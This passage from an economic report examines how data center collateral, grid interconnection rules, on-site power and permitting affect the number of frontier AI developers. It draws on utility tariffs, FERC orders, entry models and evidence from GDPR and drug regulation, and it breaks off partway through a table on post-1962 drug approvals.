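500,000 kW × 0.80 × $10 × 12 months = $48 million a year.

If the utility requires seven years of minimum bills as security, the customer must post $336 million. To pass a test that requires ten times that amount in cash, a company would need $3.36 billion.

These terms are assumptions and don't come from any particular utility. AEP Ohio's formula gives a similar result at the same demand charge. Its 85% minimum comes to $51 million a year, or $612 million over 12 years. If the collateral is half of that total, it is about $306 million, or somewhat less if the minimum rises during the ramp.

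The demand charge makes a large difference. Feng and colleagues modeled the bills of a hypothetical 25-megawatt data center under several utilities' rates. The table applies some of their average demand charges to the 500-megawatt example, keeping the 80% minimum and seven years of security.

| Demand charge used | Per kW per year | Minimum bill per year | Seven years' security | Ten times the security |
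|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncor, Texas | $44 | $18 million | $123 million | $1.2 billion |
| The illustration | $120 | $48 million | $336 million | $3.4 billion |
| Dominion's new rate, Virginia | $244 | $98 million | $683 million | $6.8 billion |
| ComEd, Illinois | $383 | $153 million | $1.07 billion | $10.7 billion |

Only the Dominion rate has a minimum bill. The ComEd figure is probably too high for a site this large, because Feng and colleagues had to use a rate that includes the cost of local distribution lines.

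Security can also cover more than demand charges. In agreements that utilities negotiated case by case, it has often equaled about ten years of expected energy costs, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). A 500-megawatt site running at 89% of capacity uses about 3.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At the 6.67 cents per kilowatt-hour that Feng and colleagues calculated for energy in Oncor's territory, ten years of energy would cost about $2.6 billion.

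A customer rarely has to provide the full sum in cash. If a bank charged 1.5% a year for a letter of credit, a $336 million guarantee would cost about $5 million a year. But a bank that doubts the customer's credit may require a cash deposit of the full $336 million, which the customer could otherwise have spent on construction.

Even $336 million of collateral is under 2% of the roughly $19 billion that a 500-megawatt AI data center costs with its chips, so a company that has already raised the $19 billion can afford it. But the collateral may be due well before the rest of the financing is in place. If a developer has spent only about $1 million on its site, as Project Aquila's had, a demand for several hundred million dollars could end the project unless a tenant or investor with good credit steps in.

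### What happened to AEP Ohio's queue

AEP Ohio stopped signing up new data centers in March 2023 because it could not plan for the volume of requests. According to Tomich (2026), in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*, 50 customers eventually requested a total of 30 gigawatts, roughly three times New York City's peak demand. The utility proposed special terms for data centers in May 2024.

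Two rival settlements followed that October. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Data Center Coalition were among the parties to the first. AEP Ohio, the regulator's staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart were among those that signed the second. On July 9, 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) chose the second and told AEP Ohio to lift its moratorium as soon as possible. PUCO (2025) said that this settlement protected other customers from the risk of paying for underused equipment. In September, the commission rejected Amazon and Google's challenge to the decision, according to Industrial Info Resources' *New Ohio Rules Help Rein in Power Demand* (2025).

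The queue then shrank in two steps.

| Stage | Data center load |
|---|---|
| Requests before the tariff | More than 30,000 MW |
| Developers asked and paid for a load study | 13,023 MW at 36 sites |
| Customers signed service agreements by February 2026 | 5,642 MW |
| Agreements AEP Ohio had signed before the tariff | 12,219 MW |

The first step gives little evidence that strict financial terms eliminated four-fifths of the competition. About 17 gigawatts disappeared when developers had to name a site they controlled and pay at most about $100,000. No company able to build a data center of several hundred megawatts would give up over such a fee, and a developer without rights to any land had not got far with its project. AEP Ohio's director of economic development, Zach Miller, described the speculative applicants to Tomich as "tire kickers". The Ohio Manufacturers' Association called the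 30-gigawatt figure "inflated" and asked the commission to investigate.

Duplicate requests also inflate a queue. If five landlords compete to house the same one-gigawatt tenant, the utility may receive five gigawatts of requests for one gigawatt of chips. Four of those requests will disappear once the tenant chooses, and the number of AI developers stays the same. A single company can also apply in several states while it decides where to build. PJM, the grid operator for the wider region, had planned to procure 6,800 megawatts of power supply for expected data centers. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, Jefferies analysts thought the purchase could be as small as 630 megawatts, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. This suggests that demand was exaggerated outside Ohio too.

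The second step is harder to interpret. Customers with 7,381 megawatts of studied projects did not sign after seeing the contract, the collateral and the expected date of service, but the totals do not show why. Some may have been unable to raise the collateral. Others may have disliked a 12-year commitment, lost a tenant or found an earlier connection in another state. New Project Media's account of AEP Ohio's February letter divides the signed load by area, with 4,842 megawatts in central Ohio and 800 elsewhere, but does not name the signers. Determining whether the collateral excluded smaller companies would require the names and credit ratings of the customers that signed and those that declined, as well as information on whether those that declined built elsewhere.

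Amazon, Google and Microsoft opposed the tariff, which is some evidence that large companies did not want it as a barrier to rivals. They argued alongside smaller data center companies, and the industry wanted shorter contracts and more flexible ramps. But a company that opposes a rule because of its cost can still gain if the rule costs its competitors more. The three would have little trouble passing AEP Ohio's credit ratings test, whereas a new data center company would probably have to post collateral.

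The tariff also ended a moratorium that had kept out new data centers regardless of their finances. In 2025, a newcomer with a real project and a creditworthy tenant could get a contract, which had been impossible in 2024. Companies that signed before the tariff did better still, because they are exempt from its new requirements unless they expand by more than 25 megawatts. They hold 68% of AEP Ohio's contracted data center load.

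The tariff addresses only some of the costs Ohio's households face. Summer electricity bills in Columbus rose 27% in 2025, mostly because of higher prices in PJM's auctions for power plant capacity. AEP Ohio owns wires and is not allowed to build power plants, so its minimum bill mainly protects other customers from paying for unused wires. Customers across the region still pay more if data centers push up the price of generation.

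### FERC's orders to the grid operators

State commissions set the terms on which utilities sell power to data centers. FERC, the federal commission reviewing Project Jupiter's gas pipeline, also regulates interstate transmission. In much of the country, six grid operators manage that transmission on behalf of many utilities, and together they serve nearly two-thirds of US electricity demand. The largest, PJM, covers 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, DC. It expects its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with 30 of those gigawatts coming from data centers.

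On June 18, 2026, FERC sent an order to each of the six grid operators. In its order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC preliminarily found that PJM's rules appear to be unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory because they lack clear terms for large loads. Large loads are, roughly, single sites that draw at least 50 megawatts from high-voltage lines. PJM had 60 days to defend its rules or explain how it would change them.

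White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* describes what FERC wants in all six regions. Studies should take no more than 60 to 90 days. Applicants should meet stricter requirements as they advance and disclose similar pending requests, which would expose duplicates. Customers taking transmission service for a large load should guarantee a minimum payment toward grid costs, backed by collateral based on the megawatts they request. They can count collateral already posted under a state-approved tariff, so a data center should not have to secure the same obligation twice. The operators should offer faster connections to customers willing to use less power when the grid is short of capacity.

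FERC told PJM to give companies time to finish agreements that are nearly complete and to minimize disruption to existing ones. This is fair to companies that planned under the old rules, but as in Ohio, it benefits those that arrived early.

Majkut and colleagues compared the six operators' existing rules with FERC's five areas of reform and found only 6 of the 30 combinations plausibly sufficient. Protection against shifting costs to other customers was the weakest area. All six operators filed proposals between November 13 and 19, after FERC extended the deadline. Gayed gives the main terms of every proposal except the one from California's operator.

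| Operator | Some of the proposed terms | Price at which interruptible customers must cut back |
|---|---|---|
| PJM (mid-Atlantic) | Studies of power plants and large loads together within 12 months | None; must respond within five minutes of an instruction |
| MISO (Midwest) | $250,000 nonrefundable application fee; customers pay for upgrades even if they never build | $100 per MWh |
| SPP (Great Plains) | Region pays for upgrades only up to $500,000 per MW or $25 million, whichever is less | $25 per MWh |
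| NYISO (New York) | Interruptible service | $200 per MWh |
| ISO New England | $50,000 application fee and $150,000 study deposit | $250 per MWh |

The application fees are too small to affect who can train a frontier model, but grid upgrades could cost the customer far more. SPP's proposal would limit the region's contribution to upgrades to $25 million for any site above 50 megawatts. If a 500-megawatt data center required $200 million of upgrades, the customer would pay at least $175 million.

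Interruptible service lets a data center start before all the upgrades are finished, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains in connection with an earlier order. The cost depends on how often service is interrupted. New England's price currently exceeds the $250 threshold in about 1% of hours, or 88 hours a year, according to Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026). SPP's much lower threshold would presumably lead to more interruptions. A training run can stop and later resume from a saved copy, although expensive chips sit idle in the meantime. Customers using a model will not wait that long, but a company with data centers in several regions can send their requests to another site.

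PJM suspends the service for 120 days if a customer fails to reduce its use once, and ends it after a second failure. Most data centers have backup generators that can take over quickly. PJM (2026) reported that on July 22, 2026, nearly 3.9 gigawatts of data centers in its region switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance on the grid. The unplanned switch affected voltage across a wide area, so PJM also wants to require data centers to stay connected through minor disturbances.

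It is uncertain whether the proposals will shorten the wait. PJM (2026) says its combined study would take one year instead of two and would require proof of financing earlier, to remove speculative projects. Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that putting power plants and data centers into one enormous queue will slow down both. Miller is director of transmission policy at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, a group for large electricity customers. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that in October FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan, including special treatment for data centers that bring their own new generation. According to Howland, FERC objected that the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory.

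The orders do not cover the southeastern and western utilities outside the six regions. They also do not cover most of Texas, where ERCOT had planned to study requests of at least 75 megawatts in batches before the state paused approvals in August.

### Power plants at the data center

A developer that cannot wait for a grid connection can build its own power plant next to the data center. Majkut and colleagues cite a SemiAnalysis forecast that developers will build more than 40 gigawatts of data centers with on-site generation. They also cite the research firm Halcyon, which counted 28 gigawatts of gas plants in development for this purpose. They expect that many of these gas plants may never reach the final stages of development and that some will later seek a grid connection.

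Generating power on site lets a developer avoid posting some of the collateral required for grid power, but it takes a larger amount of capital. At an illustrative $2,000 per kilowatt, a 500-megawatt gas plant would cost $1 billion. A site with no grid connection also needs spare generators to cover repairs and breakdowns, and 25% extra capacity would raise the cost to $1.25 billion. That is nearly four times the $336 million in the collateral example, and the developer has to spend it, whereas the utility eventually releases collateral if the customer pays its bills.

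A developer can also combine the two. AEP Ohio lets a customer subtract on-site generation from its contracted capacity if the customer installs equipment that instantly keeps its grid use below the limit. If the 500-megawatt data center supplied 300 megawatts itself, it would contract for only 200, and the security in the illustration would fall from $336 million to $134 million. The 300 megawatts of generation would cost about $600 million, excluding any spare units. This makes sense for a developer that needs the power early and can raise the money, but it does not help one that is short of capital.

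FERC also found it unreasonable for large sites to avoid transmission charges by deducting their own generation from their demand, since they still rely on the grid for stability and backup. PJM proposes to allow this deduction only up to 50 megawatts, and New England's grid operator would not allow it for large loads at all.

Gas turbines are also in short supply. A few manufacturers make most of the large ones, and buyers commonly reserve production slots years in advance. One manufacturer, GE Vernova, has a $196.7 billion backlog, according to Gayed, but that figure includes grid equipment, so it is not a direct measure of the wait for turbines. A company seeking a large turbine today has to compete with utilities and hyperscalers that ordered earlier. Smaller turbines, engines and fuel cells can be quicker to get, but they often cost more per unit of electricity.

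An on-site power plant needs an air permit, and Oracle gave up seeking one for Project Jupiter's gas turbines. Permits for backup generators usually limit their running hours, so they can't easily substitute for the plant. On-site generation avoids the grid queue but makes a project more dependent on environmental regulators, gas pipelines and equipment makers.

Hyperscalers can order turbines before settling every detail of a site and move them to another site if the project fails. A developer with a single site usually needs a lender, who will want to see a permit, a fuel supply and a tenant with good credit before financing the plant. SpaceX is better able to order turbines early than a startup renting its first cluster.

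### Long-term power contracts

Alternatively, someone else can build the power plant. In a power purchase agreement, a buyer promises to purchase a plant's output for many years at an agreed price. The plant's owner borrows the construction money against this promise. The buyer avoids most of the up-front cost, but the lenders depend on its payments, so they care about its credit.

If the 500-megawatt data center bought all its electricity for 15 years at 6.67 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would commit to paying about $3.9 billion. Most of this is not an additional cost, because the data center would have to buy electricity anyway. The risk is that the tenant leaves or that the data center opens after the power plant is ready. A hyperscaler can use the electricity elsewhere in its network or absorb the loss on reselling it, but a company with one site has few such options.

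The largest companies already buy on this scale. Industrial Info Resources reported that in January 2026 Meta expanded its nuclear agreements to include Vistra, which owns existing reactors, and TerraPower and Oklo, which are developing new designs. New reactors take years to build, so such agreements will do little for a training run in 2027, but they could give Meta an advantage in the 2030s if they succeed.

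A contract for electricity does not provide a grid connection. The data center must still wait in the same grid connection queue, and the lines that deliver its power may need upgrades. But supply and connection are becoming more closely linked. New England's grid operator proposes requiring large customers who want uninterrupted service to bring new generating capacity, with details to follow in 2027. The US Department of Energy has urged PJM to track which data centers are delayed or canceled so that it can assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible, according to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026).

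The White House has asked companies to make a similar commitment voluntarily. In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to build, bring or buy the power their data centers need and to pay for the associated grid upgrades. The pledge lacks the legal force of a tariff, and companies of this size were already making many such payments under state rules. If regulators make it a condition for connecting to the grid, every new data center would need either its own generation or a supplier willing to build generation based on the data center's credit. Established hyperscalers could meet that condition directly, but a smaller landlord would need a guarantee from its tenant or another company, such as the one Google provided for Fluidstack at Lake Mariner.

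## When a higher cost removes competitors and when it does not

Deposits, permit fees and power bills make data centers more expensive, but they do not necessarily reduce the number of competitors. That depends mostly on how a cost varies with a company's output and whether its rivals pay it too. Economists study this with entry models, in which firms compare the profit they expect in a market with the cost of entering it.

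### Entry until profit runs out

Consider a market in which identical firms sell the same product. The price P falls as total output Q rises:

P = a − bQ.

Here a is the price at which customers would buy nothing, and b is how far the price falls with each additional unit. Every firm pays a unit cost c for each unit it makes and a fixed cost F, which is the same however much it makes. Each firm chooses its output while taking the other firms' output as given, an assumption that goes back to the economist Cournot in 1838. If there are n firms, each one earns this much before paying F:

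(a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²).

Firms keep entering until this amount only just covers F. Solving for n gives

n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1.

*Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) uses this market as an example. Suppose a − c is 100 and b is 1. The table compares a higher fixed cost with a higher unit cost.

| Case | Firms | Output per firm | Total output | Price above the original unit cost |
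|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: F = 100 | 9 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| F rises to 400 | 4 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| c rises by 10 for everyone | 8 | 10 | 80 | 20 |

Total output and the price are the same after either increase, but the higher fixed cost removes five firms and the higher unit cost removes only one. When the unit cost rises by 10, the price also rises by 10, so firms lose only the sales that the higher price drives away. To cover a fixed cost of 400, each firm has to sell twice as much at twice the margin, and the market has room for only four such firms.

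Corchón and Fradera show in *Comparative statics in Cournot free entry equilibrium* that, under much more general conditions than in this example, a higher fixed cost never increases the number of firms and never makes each one smaller. They find that the effect of a higher unit cost is ambiguous without further assumptions.

AI developers do not sell identical products, but Cournot's model fits them in one important way, because they commit to computing capacity well before they set prices. Sun's *Oligopoly* (2016) gives a case in which firms that first buy capacity and then compete on price earn exactly the profits of Cournot's model. For a developer, the fixed cost F includes experiments and training runs, which cost the same however many customers the finished AI model has. The computing that answers customers' requests is mostly a unit cost. A charge per megawatt therefore raises both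 the fixed cost and the unit cost. At OpenAI, which used about half its chips for research and training in 2025, the charge would fall about equally on the two.

Because the number of firms must be a whole number, a cost increase may not remove any. In the example, five firms can survive at any fixed cost from just above 204 up to 278. A market with five firms might therefore lose none after a 36% increase, or lose one after a tiny increase, depending on where in that range its fixed cost started. For a different demand curve, Corchón and Fradera's bound implies that five firms could each earn a profit of up to 44% of their fixed cost without attracting a sixth. With about five American frontier developers, a small increase in siting, power or permitting costs would probably not change the number unless one of them was already close to leaving the market.

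The formula compares markets after firms have adjusted to the cost. If F rises to 400 after nine firms have each paid 100, all nine stay because they can't recover that money by leaving. Newcomers stay out. Economists call this unrecoverable spending a sunk cost. Frontier developers are less protected than these nine firms because they need new sites every year or two and have to pay again for each one.

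Growth in the market works against a rising fixed cost. Polo (2019), in *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, includes market size S in the model, so that the number of firms becomes

n = (a − c)√(S/(bF)) − 1.

If the market quadruples and F stays at 100, the number of firms rises from nine to 19, but if F also quadruples, the number stays at nine. There is some empirical evidence for this in a study by Lieberman of chemical products. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the study found market size and sunk costs were both important in determining how many firms made a product.

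Losing firms is not always bad for the economy. Mankiw and Whinston show that too many firms enter a market like this one, because an entrant counts the sales it takes from other firms as a gain, although society gains nothing from the transfer. Where three firms would be best for customers and firms together, seven enter. In the example with nine firms, the total surplus (the value to customers minus all costs) is 4,050. A license fee of 300 per firm would remove five firms but raise the surplus to 4,400, provided the government puts the money to use. If each firm instead had to spend the 300 on lawyers and idle equipment, the surplus would fall to 3,200. Waiting and litigation are closer to this wasteful case than to the license fee. The argument for fewer firms is also weaker when products differ, because customers then benefit from variety.

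### Permits and power in limited supply

So far, any firm willing to pay the cost could enter. A moratorium or a grid with no spare capacity removes that option. Suppose the government issues only five permits in the original market, where F is 100. Each holder then earns a profit of 178. A sixth firm would pay up to 178 for a permit, but it cannot enter if nobody can sell it one.

If permits are transferable, the restriction becomes a cost again, and the profit goes to whoever got a permit first. For data center sites, the limit is partly a restriction and partly a cost. A frontier developer can lease a site that already has permits and power, as Anthropic did at Lake Mariner, but only a limited number are available in any one year.

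Power and permits are a small part of what a data center costs, so a higher price for them would have little effect on the total. Akimitsu argues that when any AI input is a small share of the cost, the danger is losing the supply altogether. If a utility doubled its study fee, it would deter hardly any serious developers, but if it made a developer wait until 2031 for power, it could stop that developer from training competitive models for several years.

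A shortage can also help the firms that already have capacity. If two firms sell the same product without capacity limits, each undercuts the other until the price equals the unit cost. Neither can then recover its fixed cost, and eventually one leaves. Sun gives an example in which limited capacity prevents this. Customers want 6,000 − 60p units at a price of p dollars, each unit costs $10 to make, and the two firms can make at most 1,000 and 1,400 units. The price settles at $60, so both firms earn $50 on each unit. A power shortage that held back every frontier developer could likewise keep prices high enough for the weaker ones to survive, while making it very hard for new ones to start.

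### Costs that fall harder on rivals

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if its rivals' costs rise more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, model a dominant firm that sets the price in a market with many small competitors. When the small firms' costs rise, they produce less and the price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price at which it can sell its existing output rises by more than its average cost does. None of the small firms has to go out of business, and the dominant firm doesn't have to sell at a loss, as it would in a price war. Salop and Scheffman include product standards and other government regulations among the possible ways to raise rivals' costs.

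The market with nine firms shows how large the gain can be. Suppose a new charge adds 2 to one firm's unit cost and 5 to each rival's. The price rises by 4.2. The favored firm's profit rises from zero to about 49, even though its costs are higher, and each rival loses about 15. Once one rival leaves, the other seven are slightly profitable and the favored firm earns about 75.

Most of the earlier theory dealt with costs that vary with output, as Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs*. A higher fixed cost, by contrast, gives a rival no reason to produce less as long as it stays in the market, so the favored firm gains only if a rival leaves or decides not to enter. If the other eight firms' fixed costs rise from 100 to 120, one of them leaves, and the favored firm earns about 23.

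In 1914 the aluminum producer Alcoa allegedly contracted with several electric utilities to withhold power from rival producers, according to *Exclusion and Antitrust*, an article in the *AEI Journal on Government and Society*. Alcoa bought no power from those utilities. An AI company that reserves grid capacity years ahead usually intends to use it, but rivals further back in the queue may have to wait just as long whether or not it does.

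Rules can have this effect even if no company seeks it. AEP Ohio's collateral terms, for example, cost less for companies with high credit ratings and plenty of cash, yet Amazon, Google and Microsoft opposed the tariff.

### Competition by spending more

In the entry model, F is the same for every firm and no firm chooses it. Frontier developers largely choose their own F, because spending more on training can produce a better AI model. The economist John Sutton called such spending an endogenous sunk cost; advertising and research and development are other examples. A plant that every producer has to build at about the same cost is an exogenous sunk cost.

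The difference matters most when a market grows. More customers make room for more firms when costs are exogenous, but when costs are endogenous they also make it worthwhile to spend more on quality, because the cost of developing a better product doesn't rise with the number of customers who buy it. If a large market had many small firms, one of them could outspend the rest and take much of their business. The others would have to match its spending or leave. The market can therefore grow many times over and still support only a few firms.

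A simple version of the model shows what this implies for infrastructure friction. Customers spend a fixed total S and buy whichever product offers the most quality for its price. Reaching quality u costs a firm k·u^β, where k reflects the price of inputs such as computing and β measures how steeply the cost rises with quality. If firms choose their output as before and have no other fixed cost, the number that enter satisfies

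n + 1/n − 2 = β/2.

Neither S nor k appears in this equation. When β is 6.4, there are five firms whether customers spend $10 billion or $1 trillion. If siting and power problems made computing 20% more expensive for every firm, there would still be five. They would spend as much as before but get less quality, so the models would be worse or arrive later. A charge that did not depend on quality could still remove a firm, but its effect would shrink as the market grew.

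The evidence for Sutton's theory comes from consumer industries and is fairly good. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton 2007, first published in 1991) compared twenty food and drink markets across six countries. *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang 1996) tested the theory with other data and found support for most of its predictions, including that minimum concentration is lower in markets with exogenous costs and falls faster there as the market grows.

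Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI. A developer pays a large fixed cost to train a general model, a smaller one to adapt it to each use, and a low cost for each request the model answers. A single model can write software and plan holidays, so the developer can spread the training cost across many industries as well as many customers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models has roughly tripled every year. They conclude that the number of developers a market of a given size can support "is shrinking fast".

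In the entry model, if the cost F triples each year while the market stays the same size, nine firms fall to four after one year and two after two years. If the market also triples each year, all nine stay. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether the required investment or the expected profits will grow faster.

Korinek and Vipra's account of the market up to 2024 contains evidence for both sides. GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023, but 16 labs had surpassed its original version by November 2024. One of them, xAI, reached the top three in a ranking based on users' preferences within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra infer that anyone willing to spend enough can compete at the frontier. But matching a model from early 2023 is much easier than matching the best model of the day, and prices at the time barely covered the cost of running the models. Some developers gave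 up. In March 2024 most of Inflection AI's staff moved to Microsoft in a deal worth $650 million, and Adept and Character.ai made similar deals with Amazon and Google. Korinek and Vipra link these deals to the rising cost of keeping up.

xAI's example is less reassuring where sites are hard to get. A new developer that wants to catch up in 17 months needs a lot of computing power almost at once, and a long wait for a grid connection could use up all of that time. Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which a lab with better internal models makes faster progress on its next model. If that loop is strong, a developer that loses six months waiting for power could end up more than six months behind.

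Shared ownership could add to the effect of entry costs. Amazon, for instance, has the money to train a frontier model but also owns part of Anthropic. If Amazon entered, it would take some of its sales from Anthropic, so it has less to gain from entering than a company with no such stake. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Free entry in a Cournot market with overlapping ownership*, find that in most cases a rise in entry costs deters more entry when companies are linked in this way.

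### Rules on entry and limits on each project

Some regulations make firms smaller. In *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2023) model homebuilders who face two kinds of regulation. To become a builder, a person gives up another occupation and pays a fixed entry cost. The builder then learns how productive they are, chooses how much to spend on technology, and proposes projects to a local regulator. Each additional project is harder to manage than the last, because a builder can supervise only so much.

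As one would expect from the first model, raising the entry cost reduces the number of builders. Total spending on housing is fixed in this model, so each remaining builder gets more of it, takes on more projects and invests more in technology. The total number of projects does not change.

A limit on each project works through the chance of approval. The regulator always approves a project of some minimum size, and the chance falls as the project gets larger:

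chance of approval = (minimum size / project size)^ρ,

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and a higher value means a stricter regulator. As an illustration with data centers, let the minimum be 10 megawatts and ρ be 0.5. A 1,000-megawatt site then has a 10% chance of approval, and a 250-megawatt site has a 20% chance. A company that proposes the single large site can expect 100 megawatts on average. If it proposes four sites of 250 megawatts, it can expect 200.

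Builders respond by proposing more and smaller projects, so they can give each one less attention. Their revenue falls, and they spend less on technology because they operate at too small a scale for it to pay off fully. Consistent with this prediction, American homebuilders tend to be smaller where land-use rules are stricter. D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2026) keep the contrast between the two kinds of regulation in a revised version and state that it holds for a competitive industry.

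In the model, stricter project rules make firms smaller, but they also reduce the number of builders, because building becomes less profitable and some people choose another occupation. The whole industry shrinks as a result. This is evidence against the idea that regulation always produces very large firms, but it does not show that limits on projects preserve competitors.

A limit on site size also applies more directly to companies that build data centers than to those that train models. A data center company that could get approval only for small sites might stay small, while a developer that rented from ten such companies could train as large a model as before, provided it could divide the training run among sites. The advantage would then go to companies able to manage many sites at once, as hyperscalers already do. If runs could not be divided, the limit would cap the largest run anyone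 could do where it applied. That would hurt the leading developers most, since a smaller one might not have been able to afford a run above the cap anyway.

### Predictions for AI data centers

Most real frictions combine several of these types. The table classifies the main ones by their strongest effect.

| Friction | Closest type in the models | Predicted effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
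| Power prices and demand charges | Cost per megawatt, similar for everyone | Higher prices or weaker models, with few exits |
| Permit applications and load studies | Fixed cost per site | Almost none, because the sums are so small |
| Collateral with a waiver for strong credit | Higher cost for weaker rivals | Newcomers need a guarantor or a landlord with good credit |
| Moratoriums and long waits for the grid | Limited supply | Latecomers stay out, and companies with capacity may earn more |
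| Exemptions for existing sites and contracts | Cost for newcomers only | Early builders gain until they need new sites |
| Size thresholds for stricter rules | Limit on each project | Smaller sites and more of them, with an uncertain effect on the number of developers |

Minimum bills are hard to classify. A data center that always uses its full contracted power pays nothing extra, but for one that opens half empty, part of the power bill becomes a fixed cost. Minimum bills therefore most affect companies that cannot predict their demand, probably including most new developers.

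The models give the strongest reasons to expect fewer developers where supply is limited or newcomers pay more than established companies. A charge per megawatt that is the same for every company would have to be very large to have the same effect. In the first model, n + 1 is inversely proportional to the square root of F, so a 2% increase in F lowers n + 1 by only about 1%.

These predictions are less certain when a frontier developer rents. In a competitive market, landlords would pass a higher cost on to all their tenants. If frictions drove many landlords out, the remaining ones could charge more, which would affect OpenAI and Anthropic sooner than Google and Meta, which own most of the chips they use. The gap would be smaller than the difference in rent paid, though, because Google also rents chips to Anthropic, so when rents rise, it gives up more income on every chip it keeps for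 its own models.

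## What compliance rules did to small firms in privacy, drugs, food and banking

Compliance rules govern how a company runs its business, and many of the costs they create do not grow with output. A company has to learn the rule, write procedures and train staff whether it has ten customers or ten million. The entry model predicts that such costs reduce the number of competitors. Economists have looked for this effect after new rules on privacy, drugs, meat and banking. The main difficulty is estimating what would have happened without a rule, because each rule usually applied to nearly every company in the industry at about the same time.

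### GDPR and the suppliers of websites

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how companies collect, share and use personal data. It took effect on May 25, 2018, and covers any company that handles the data of EU residents, wherever the company is based. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide annual revenue.

Most websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos, and these vendors often receive data about visitors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned more than 27,000 popular websites throughout 2018, connecting as if from France, and recorded the vendors each site used. One week after GDPR took effect, the average site had dropped about two of its 14.5 vendors. Three quarters of that drop came within two days of the deadline. The HHI rose 17% for all vendors, from 146 to 171, and 25%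 for advertising vendors, from 348 to 436.

An HHI of 171 is still very low, equivalent to about 58 equal-sized vendors, down from 68. Johnson and colleagues measured market share by the number of websites a vendor served and had no data on prices or revenue. But concentration clearly rose, and Google and Facebook account for all of the increase. Among the other vendors, concentration fell by 6%. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, then dropped one, kept Google's 99% of the time.

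The small vendors lost customers whether or not they could afford to comply, whereas in the entry model a firm leaves because it cannot cover its fixed cost. Johnson and colleagues suggest that business customers may prefer large vendors because they expect a better product, or better compliance and so less legal risk.

By the end of 2018, average vendor use and the overall HHI had returned to their earlier levels, but sites still used 6% fewer advertising vendors than before, and the HHI for advertising vendors was 6% higher. The recovery is hard to interpret because GDPR covered so much of the web that the study had no clean control group. Vendor use had grown by about 6% in the year before the law. If that growth had continued, the average site would have had about 15 vendors at the end of 2018 instead of 14.6, so part of the loss may have lasted.

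Weak enforcement may also explain the recovery. Regulators issued no GDPR fines in this industry until December 2020, and websites may have taken vendors back once they saw little risk. The change in the first week is better evidence of GDPR's effect, since a gradual trend can't explain a fall within two days. Concentration also rose by 19% among vendors that probably used personal data and by only 6% among the rest, as one would expect if GDPR was the cause.

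### GDPR and mobile apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a much larger effect in Google's app store, using data on 4.1 million apps collected between July 2016 and October 2019. The number of available apps fell by almost a million, or about a third, between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018. After GDPR took effect, new apps appeared at about half the earlier rate. The data end five quarters later, so they cannot show whether entry recovered after that.

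People would have used some of the missing apps. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google was removing outdated apps from its store at the same time, having announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support recent versions of Android. Google's store lost 116,654 apps on one day in March 2018, almost two months before GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after GDPR, continuing an earlier decline.

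This objection badly weakens the claim that GDPR drove out a third of existing apps. It weakens the finding on new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues found that entry to Apple's store also fell by about half, which Google's clear-out can't explain. However, entry to both stores began to fall in mid-2017. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating the law, but the app market may instead have been maturing.

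The study also counts apps rather than companies, so a developer that withdrew three of its five apps to save on compliance would count as three exits while staying in business. Its results are therefore better evidence about the number of products than about the number of competitors.

### Drug approval after 1962

Drug approval resembles a data center permit more closely than GDPR does, because a company needs permission for each new product before earning anything from it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed the safety of new drugs since 1938. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress also required companies to prove that a drug worked and gave the FDA control over how they tested it on people. FDA reviews took about seven months on average in the late 1950s. By the early 1970s, developing a new drug took eight to ten years and cost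 more than $10 million.

Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977) compared the five years before the change with the ten years after it. It measured innovation by a new drug's sales in its first three years.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies with at least one new drug | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Share of innovation from the four most innovative companies | 46.2% | 54.6% | 61.0% |
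| Share of innovation from the four companies with the highest sales | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Share of all drug sales held by the four companies with the highest sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

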